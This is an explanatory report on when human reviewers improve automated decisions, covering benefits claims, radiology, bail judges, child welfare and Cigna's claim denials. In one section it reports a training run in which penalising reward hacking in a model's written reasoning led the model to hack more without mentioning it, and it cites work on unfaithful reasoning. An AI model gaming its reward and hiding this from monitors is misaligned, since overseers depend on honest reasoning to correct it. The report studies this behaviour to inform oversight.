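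Systematic errors are the hardest to excuse by citing overall accuracy. If 50 claimants a year leave hospital partway through a payment period and the system gets all their claims wrong, it still decides 99.95% of all claims correctly. A caseworker who handles one such claim a year has almost no chance of seeing the pattern.

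## When human review makes decisions more accurate

A caseworker's review improves accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds, which depends on both the system's accuracy and the caseworker's skill.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils by overriding them. After review, the correct decisions are the right outputs that the reviewer left alone, *a*(1 − *f*), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer put right, (1 − *a*)*h*. Joint accuracy is therefore

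*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, or in other words if

*h* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If a system is 95% accurate, human review improves accuracy only when the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects is more than 19 times the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. If the system is 99% accurate, the first share must be more than 99 times the second.

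Suppose the agency's caseworkers correct half of the wrong outputs and spoil 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 25. Over 100,000 claims, the results would be:

| System's accuracy | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,900 | 4,400 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 2,480 |

The caseworkers are equally skilled in both rows, but in the second they have far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. Their review stops improving accuracy once the system is more than about 96.2% accurate. To improve on a system that is 99% accurate, they would have to wrongly change no more than about one correct output in 200 while still catching half of the errors.

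A reviewer who ignores the system's output and decides each case from scratch improves accuracy only if they are more accurate than the system. But a less accurate reviewer can still help by overriding rarely and on good evidence. Suppose caseworkers overrode a 99% accurate system only when a document plainly contradicted its output. They might correct 10% of its errors and wrongly change one in 2,000 of its correct outputs. Over 100,000 decisions, that would remove 100 errors and add about 50.

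### When some errors do more harm

The formula counts every error equally, so it can give the wrong answer about whether review is worthwhile when some errors do more harm than others. The improved benefits system correctly flags 1,980 wrongful claims, misses 20 and flags 490 legitimate ones. Suppose caseworkers check only the flagged claims, and clear half of the legitimate ones and a fifth of the wrongful ones. Then 245 people keep their payments, but the agency pays another 396 wrongful claims, and total errors rise from 510 to 661.

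If the agency considers wrongly stopping a payment three times as bad as wrongly making one, review reduces the harm from 1,490 units to 1,151. Review is worthwhile at any ratio above about 1.6, even though it makes the agency's decisions less accurate.

In child protection, human reviewers who prevented 300 needless investigations but missed 50 children at risk would improve accuracy. They would still do more harm than good if missing a child at risk were more than six times as bad as investigating a family needlessly.

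### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.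 They identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These results may not apply to current systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies and checking samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination did better when people and AI handled different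 parts of the task, but the researchers treat this as a possible cause that still needs testing.

Laboratory experiments may also understate how well reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how each case turned out. There was tentative evidence that humans and AI together did better in studies that gave this feedback. Caseworkers often don't get it either.

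Most of these studies report only overall accuracy, which does not reveal how many errors reviewers corrected and how many they added. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published the detailed counts for seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. Review beat the AI alone in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians' own first answers were at least slightly more accurate than the AI's. The counts from two of the studies give these rates:

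| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers correct | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| AI accuracy (*a*) | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Wrong outputs corrected (*h*) | 66.3% | 41.9% |
| Right outputs spoiled (*f*) | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| *h* / *f* | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy after review | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The knee radiologists caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected one in five of its correct diagnoses. In 238 of those 249 cases, the radiologist had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the AI's correct one.

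Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit this pattern, because radiologists who started with the right answer kept it 91% of the time when the AI disagreed. Overall, the study's radiologists would have done better to trust the AI more.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In the most informative experiment on this problem, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI system's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

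The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The estimates made their diagnoses more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Their diagnoses did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have and which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

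Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent evidence when it came from the same image. Suppose the odds of disease are 1 to 5 and a shadow on the X-ray triples them to 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence triples the odds again to 9 to 5, or 64%, and thinks disease is more likely than not.

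In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit, but double counting the evidence can make radiologists less accurate than they were without the AI. A caseworker could make the same mistake by treating a flag and the payroll record that triggered it as two separate reasons to stop a payment.

### Overrides by judges

In many parts of the United States, judges see a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial or how to sentence an offender. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted such scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges kept their discretion. That reasoning is more persuasive if judges improve decisions when they depart from the scores.

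*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether human review made bail decisions more accurate, using 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

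A judge may override the algorithm because they disagree about how risky a defendant is, or because they think the courts should release more people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would have made if it released the same share of defendants. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, or roughly 750 more defendants out of about 31,400 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

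The other 10% beat the algorithm, although they had no better access to information. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that listed the factors behind the score and others the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race.

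The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became stricter with unrelated defendants. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 points. The better judges' release rate showed no similar drop.

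Ten percent of 62 judges is only about six people, so these differences are weak evidence at best, but they suggest that extra information is not enough if reviewers can't tell which parts matter.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A more encouraging example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. When it predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault then set some of the tool's data to zero, so staff saw wrong scores without warning.

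De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had chosen the right calls to investigate.

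Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all the tool's mandatory marks and 43% of the mistaken ones. They also overrode a substantial share of the correct marks, though some of those overrides may have been sensible, since staff had to consider more than the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had heard the call, could look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The fault had corrupted the score but not the records, so staff could check one against the other. Errors would have been much harder to catch if the records themselves had been wrong. Staff corrected many individual scores but do not seem to have realised that the tool had a fault.

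### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If reviewing every case does more harm than good, an organisation can review only the cases the system is unsure about. This is called *selective review*, or *deferral* in computer science. Suppose the 99% accurate benefits system is unsure about 4,000 of its 100,000 claims, and those include 700 of its 1,000 errors. If caseworkers corrected half of those errors and wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs, total errors would fall from 1,000 to 716. Even if they wrongly changed 10%, because uncertain claims are harder, the total would still fall slightly, to 980. Errors would also make up 17.5% of the claims they reviewed instead of 1%, which should help them stay alert.

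To set the threshold, the agency needs to compare the system's accuracy with its caseworkers' accuracy at each level of confidence. Suppose the system is well calibrated, and tests show that caseworkers correctly decide 78% of the claims on which it is 60% confident, 84% of those on which it is 84% confident, and 90% of those on which it is 97% confident. The agency should then send caseworkers the claims on which the system is less than 84% confident and let the system decide the rest. It would lower the threshold if staff time were expensive. It might also set a higher threshold for stopping payments than for continuing them, because wrongly stopping a payment does more harm.

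*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used this method in a fact-checking experiment. The researchers measured how accurately people judged statements as true or false at each level of AI confidence, then predicted how well five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI would perform. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent people the rest along with the AI's estimate, though leaving out the estimate made almost no difference.

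That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The participants were untrained and the statements had answers that anyone could look up, so the result may not apply to professionals who know something the model doesn't.

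Selective review cannot catch errors in decisions to which the system gives high confidence scores. In the benefits example, 300 of the 1,000 errors are in claims that no caseworker sees. If the system always gives high confidence scores to its decisions that claimants in hospital are ineligible, no caseworker will see those claims, even if the scores are well calibrated overall.

The faulty scores in Allegheny County show how serious the risk could be when people review only the cases a system is unsure about. Staff investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. Among calls that should have been marked mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share whether the displayed score was high or low. If the county had automatically closed low-scoring calls, staff could not have caught the mandatory calls that were wrongly scored low. An organisation that uses selective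 review should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases the system is confident about.

### The case for removing the reviewer

If a system makes fewer mistakes alone than with a reviewer, keeping the reviewer means accepting avoidable harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes an imaginary medical tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. For review to help, the share of the tool's errors that the doctors corrected would have to be more than nine times the share of its right answers that they changed to wrong ones. If they corrected 40% of the errors, they could spoil no more than about 4.4% of the right answers, whereas the clinicians in the knee study spoiled 20%.

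Angelova and colleagues likewise conclude that automating release decisions could substantially reduce misconduct. This is a strong argument for automation where accuracy is the only concern, although people may have other reasons for wanting a human involved. An organisation can also keep only some of its reviewers. The court could let the few judges with good records override the algorithm and restrict the rest, provided it could reliably identify the good ones.

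It is difficult to identify the reviewers who improve accuracy because the correct answer is often unknown. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed one. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by studying a court that assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient judges released many defendants similar to those whom stricter judges detained, so the researchers used the released defendants' behaviour to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved. Without that step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The X-ray study had a similar limitation because it measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

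However, if an agency can't tell whether its system is right, it can't tell whether its caseworkers' overrides are right either, so this doubt is no reason to favour the caseworkers. To estimate *h* and *f*, the agency would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, including some where caseworkers had overridden the system and some where they had accepted its decision.

Comparing the average accuracy of people and machines also ignores whether they make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that their judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same data or conventional assumptions. A doctor who misses everything the tool misses cannot correct those errors, however good they are otherwise. In the knee study, by contrast, the AI and the radiologist's first answer were both wrong in only 5.4% of cases. Someone who always knew which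 of the two to believe would have been right about 95% of the time, far above the 77% that the radiologists achieved. An organisation that removed the radiologists would lose that potential gain, but achieving it would require a better way to settle their disagreements with the AI.

Reviewers can also protect against errors when a change in the law or a fault in the data makes a system less accurate. The Allegheny staff did this, but people do not always handle unfamiliar cases better than machines do. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those in its training data. Reviewers' habits also change, as Wang and Baiocchi stress, so the values of *h* and *f* from a short pilot may soon be out of date.

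Reviewing every claim to guard against system faults can also add more errors than it removes. At 99% accuracy, the caseworkers in the first example add 1,480 errors per 100,000 claims. If a fault reduced the system's accuracy to 90% and they performed as before, they would remove 3,200. The fault would have to be present for nearly a third of all claims processed before constant review reduced the total number of errors.

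Thoroughly investigating a random sample of 1,000 claims would reveal such a fault much more cheaply, since the number of errors in the sample would rise from about 10 to about 100. But if a fault affected only 50 claimants a year, the sample would probably include none of them, and the agency would be more likely to hear about it from the claimants.

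## Explanations, interfaces and training that help reviewers find errors

An agency should not have to rely on claimants to find errors that its own caseworkers could have caught. Designers have proposed many ways to help reviewers catch them, from showing an explanation beside each output to planting mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, groups most of these methods by purpose. Some are meant to make reviewers weigh the evidence themselves, while others are meant to help them judge how far to trust the system.

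Either approach can backfire if reviewers become more suspicious of everything. Suppose the agency's caseworkers correct half of the wrong outputs from a 95% accurate system and wrongly change 2% of the right ones, which leaves 4,400 errors in 100,000 claims. After a new warning appears on their screens, they correct 60% and wrongly change 3%. They now catch 500 more errors but introduce 950 more, so the total rises to 4,850, although a researcher who counted only the wrong outputs that people accepted would see an improvement.

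### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Claimants need an explanation to decide whether to challenge a decision, while caseworkers need one to check the system's output. Suppose deciding a claim from the file takes 20 minutes. If the system explains a flag as "income pattern inconsistent with declared circumstances", the caseworker can check this only by working through the whole file, which takes the same 20 minutes. If the explanation is "two employers from 1 to 14 March", with links to both payroll records, the caseworker can see in two minutes that the first job ended in February.

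*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong outputs only when checking took less effort than solving the task. The participants solved mazes, where tracing a marked route is much quicker than finding one. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises the wider research and adds that explanations can also help when people stand to gain from using them or when the design forces them to engage.

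A persuasive explanation can do harm because a system can produce reasons for a wrong output as easily as for a right one. Suppose 95% of a system's outputs are right, and its explanations sound plausible for 95% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. A plausible explanation then lowers the chance that the output is wrong only from 5% to 4.7%, but it may reassure a caseworker far more than that. Checking the record that the explanation cites can be more informative. If the caseworker would find a contradiction there for 60% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones, finding one raises the chance that the output is wrong from 5% to 76%.

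Experiments with language models fit this account. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which users were better at checking and correcting a data analysis when software split it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

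Professionals can be misled too. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a study in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a recommendation with a brief justification did about as well overall as those without one, but they did worse when the recommendation was wrong.

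### An experiment on explanation formats

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not remove the model's mistakes from the advice.

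| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | – | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

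For the ranked list, accuracy and the last two rows refer to the first diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their results show a benefit over the ranked list, but not over the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis. These rates are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

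The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, but they also had better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of those points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. There, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

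The ranked list shows that giving reviewers more options does not necessarily make them think more. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. This cannot be the whole explanation, because radiologists mostly gave the first diagnosis across the seven cases where it was wrong, even though the correct one was second on the list in three of them.

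The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so an agency that asked its staff which screen they preferred might learn little about which one works. The AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists, even though it was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. With a current model, the main question might be whether an explanation keeps reviewers from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

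### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can be easy to understand even if it has little to do with why the system produced its output. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what the system actually relied on. Suppose the system flags a claim mainly because of the claimant's postcode, but its explanation mentions two employers. That explanation can still help the caseworker decide this claim, because the caseworker can check the payroll records whatever the system relied on. But an auditor looking for unlawful discrimination would learn nothing from it about the postcode, and the caseworker would misjudge which claims the system is likely to get wrong.

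Chua and Evans (2025) tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning by adding cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. In the other 41% of cases, R1's reasoning gave a reader no sign of what had changed the answer.

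Developers can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but hacking-related features became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

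If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures are not an estimate of how often released models hack silently.

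The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. A benefits agency would create a similar incentive if it disciplined caseworkers for noting in a file that they had skipped a check. Some would start doing the checks, but others would keep skipping them without recording it.

A reviewer should therefore treat stated reasons as leads to follow up. The agency's technical staff could test whether the postcode matters by running the same claim with a different postcode and seeing whether the flag disappears. Chua and Evans used the same approach when they added a cue and saw the answer change.

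### Confidence scores and warnings

A confidence score is easy to display and quick to read. It is meant to direct the caseworker's effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong, so it helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. Even a good score can help less than expected, as the AI's estimates did in the chest X-ray experiment.

Language models can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to follow a wrong answer if it included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. A supplier should therefore test the exact phrases it plans to use.

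*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes the most direct comparison of warnings with other remedies. In a randomised experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, with advice from a language model. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model generated with the least certainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people also became more confident after a poor choice about whether to rely on the advice.

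A line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes gives caseworkers no information about the claim they are reviewing, although it costs the agency nothing and looks good in an audit.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgment first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The reviewer may have to record a decision before seeing the output, wait for the output, or ask for it. In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared these three designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

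The order might matter because people who have not yet formed a view are easier to sway. Barot suggests this is one reason bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They worked least well for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for pieces of writing. A design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, while combining several designs may have been useless or even harmful. An agency could therefore ask a caseworker one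 pointed question, such as whether the payroll record shows an end date, instead of adding several steps.

Deciding first has two other drawbacks. Reviewers can become attached to a wrong first answer, as the knee radiologists did, and late advice may be less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

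The main drawback is the time this takes. If caseworkers spent 20 minutes reaching their own decision on each of the 6,700 flagged claims, the agency would need about 2,230 hours a year. Doing the same for all 100,000 claims would take more than 33,000 hours, which would remove most of the reason for buying the system. But the agency would learn which claims its caseworkers and the system disagree on. Barot cites research suggesting that people's accuracy can improve most on these cases, so the agency could give them to a second caseworker.

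### Withholding the output in doubtful cases

The agency could hide the recommendation only when the system is unsure, and let the caseworker decide those cases from the file, instead of delaying every output. The chest X-ray experiment supports this idea because uncertain estimates did harm there, but leaving them out made almost no difference in the fact-checking experiment.

*AI Watchdog* cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw an answer without explanation, and less likely still when they saw a complete solution. Complete solutions may work better because they give people more to check.

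Caseworkers may also check recommendations less once they realise that the system withholds the low-confidence ones.

### Planted errors with feedback

A reviewer who checks 22,000 outputs a year from a system that makes one error in 2,000 sees only 11 errors. An agency could plant one error each working day and tell the reviewer straight away whether they caught it. This would add 1% to the workload and give the reviewer regular practice. It would also give a supervisor 220 results a year, enough to estimate the reviewer's detection rate to within about seven percentage points.

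Airports already use this method through threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Its routine use shows that planting errors is practical, but not how many more real weapons screeners find as a result. In the laboratory, the bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms.

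False alarms matter a great deal when errors are this rare. If planted errors led the reviewer to wrongly override one more correct output in every thousand, that would add up to 22 more wrong overrides a year, twice the number of real errors. The agency should therefore record needless overrides as carefully as missed errors.

The type of error planted also matters. People checking emissions figures caught most spelling mistakes but missed most errors in applying the reporting rules. An agency that planted typing mistakes would overestimate its reviewers' accuracy and train them to look for the wrong kind of error. It should base planted errors on real mistakes found in appeals and audits, and ensure that no planted recommendation can stop a real payment.

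### What training can add

General instruction about AI offers limited protection against wrong suggestions, which still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of it. Experience with AI can also make reviewers distrust it indiscriminately. In the psychiatric treatment study that Barot describes, clinicians who were more familiar with AI systems followed fewer recommendations, whether right or wrong.

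Specific training is more promising, although the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affect people more than its successes, so letting caseworkers experience the system's mistakes may do more than a lecture about automation bias. A trainer could give them 40 closed claims, including several in which the system misread a late payroll record, and go through each result with them. The agency would have to repeat the exercise after major updates, because a new version may make different mistakes.

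### What overseers say they need

The 12 graders in Faas and colleagues' workshops also designed paper versions of the screens they wanted. They asked for a clear account of their role, information about the AI's abilities and reasoning, work that felt meaningful, and contact with other people.

The first request explains some of their frustration. One grader knew they were supposed to oversee the AI, but the layout looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old grading habits. Two groups therefore decided not to ask for an accept or reject decision on every answer. Faas and colleagues suggest a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it. This could stop people from regrading everything, but a benefits agency that did the same could not tell which outputs a caseworker had checked and which nobody had opened.

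All the groups wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on the important ones. Faas and colleagues suggest showing the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which may help people understand its strengths and weaknesses better than a score beside every answer. The goal of the work also affected morale. A grader who looked for students who were failing because of an AI error had a better experience than others in the same group, one of whom felt bad about taking marks away. Caseworkers might similarly prefer to start with the households that a mistaken flag would hurt most.

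Some graders wanted a place to share strange answers with colleagues, mainly for fun. If 50 caseworkers in a benefits office each saw one odd error involving a hospital stay, a shared list could reveal a pattern that none of them would see alone. Other graders wanted the AI to have a human-like character, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias. Half of the graders were computer science students, and nobody tested whether the new screens helped people find more errors, so the designs are best treated as ideas for trials.

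### Which remedies have support outside the laboratory

The experiments on explanations, confidence displays, warnings and cognitive forcing tested people in short sessions on prepared cases. Spitzer and colleagues recruited practising radiologists but still used an online exercise, and they call for field experiments. Effects may also fade, because a daily warning or compulsory delay could easily cause the alert fatigue that Wang and Baiocchi describe.

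Access to independent evidence has the best support from ordinary work. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who could check scores against the original records, caught many wrong ones. That access wasn't randomly assigned, so the staff's experience and training may explain some of their success. But the result agrees with the experiments in which explanations helped only when people could check them easily. Airports routinely use planted errors, but this is weaker evidence of better decisions. The evidence from ordinary work is weaker still for general AI training.

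The agency should first link each flag to the record behind it, since caseworkers need that link anyway. It could then test other remedies one at a time, giving each to randomly chosen caseworkers and thoroughly investigating a sample of claims handled with and without it. After several months, it would know whether the remedy had increased the share of wrong outputs that caseworkers corrected enough to justify the extra hours and the right outputs they changed to wrong ones.

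## Time, authority and workload: the organisation around the reviewer

A link from each flag to the payroll record helps only caseworkers who have time to open it and permission to act on what they find. Managers control that time and permission through the targets, staffing levels and override procedures they set, so poor management can make even a well-designed screen ineffective.

### Four conditions for effective review

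*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* means they can change the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. *Self-control* means they can choose a course of action and follow it through, which an exhausted person may be unable to do. *Fitting intentions* means they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

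An organisation can take away a reviewer's causal power without removing the override button. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A quota can turn an override into a pseudo-option. Suppose the benefits agency expects a caseworker to clear 60 flags in a seven-hour day. Accepting a flag takes two minutes, but overriding one takes 30, because the caseworker must phone the claimant and write a justification. About 44 of the 60 flags are mistaken. To meet the target, a caseworker who instantly recognised all 44 could override only 10 and would have to accept the other 34.

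A caseworker lacks epistemic access if they see only a summary or do not have permission to open the tax records. Time pressure has much the same effect, because the caseworker cannot use a file they have no time to read. Long shifts and monitoring a system that rarely fails both weaken self-control.

Even conscientious reviewers can form the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must also catch unfair rankings by the software. If the only remedy is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager's two duties conflict. Having to explain decisions can make reviewers more careful, but it can also discourage overrides. A caseworker who must file a report after every override, but never after an acceptance, may let a doubtful flag stand because their doubts about it are hard to put into words. The agency could correct this imbalance by asking for reasons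 in a random sample of all decisions, both acceptances and overrides.

The four conditions come from philosophical analysis, and Sterz and colleagues did not test them on reviewers at work. The researchers also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because the answer varies with the job. An agency therefore has to set its own figures, such as minutes per case, before it can tell whether its caseworkers meet the conditions.

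### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. Software called PxDx compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna doesn't consider the procedure necessary for that diagnosis, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to decide such cases. Internal records showed that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patients' records, and one recalled that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

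At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had less than ten seconds per claim. Each month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

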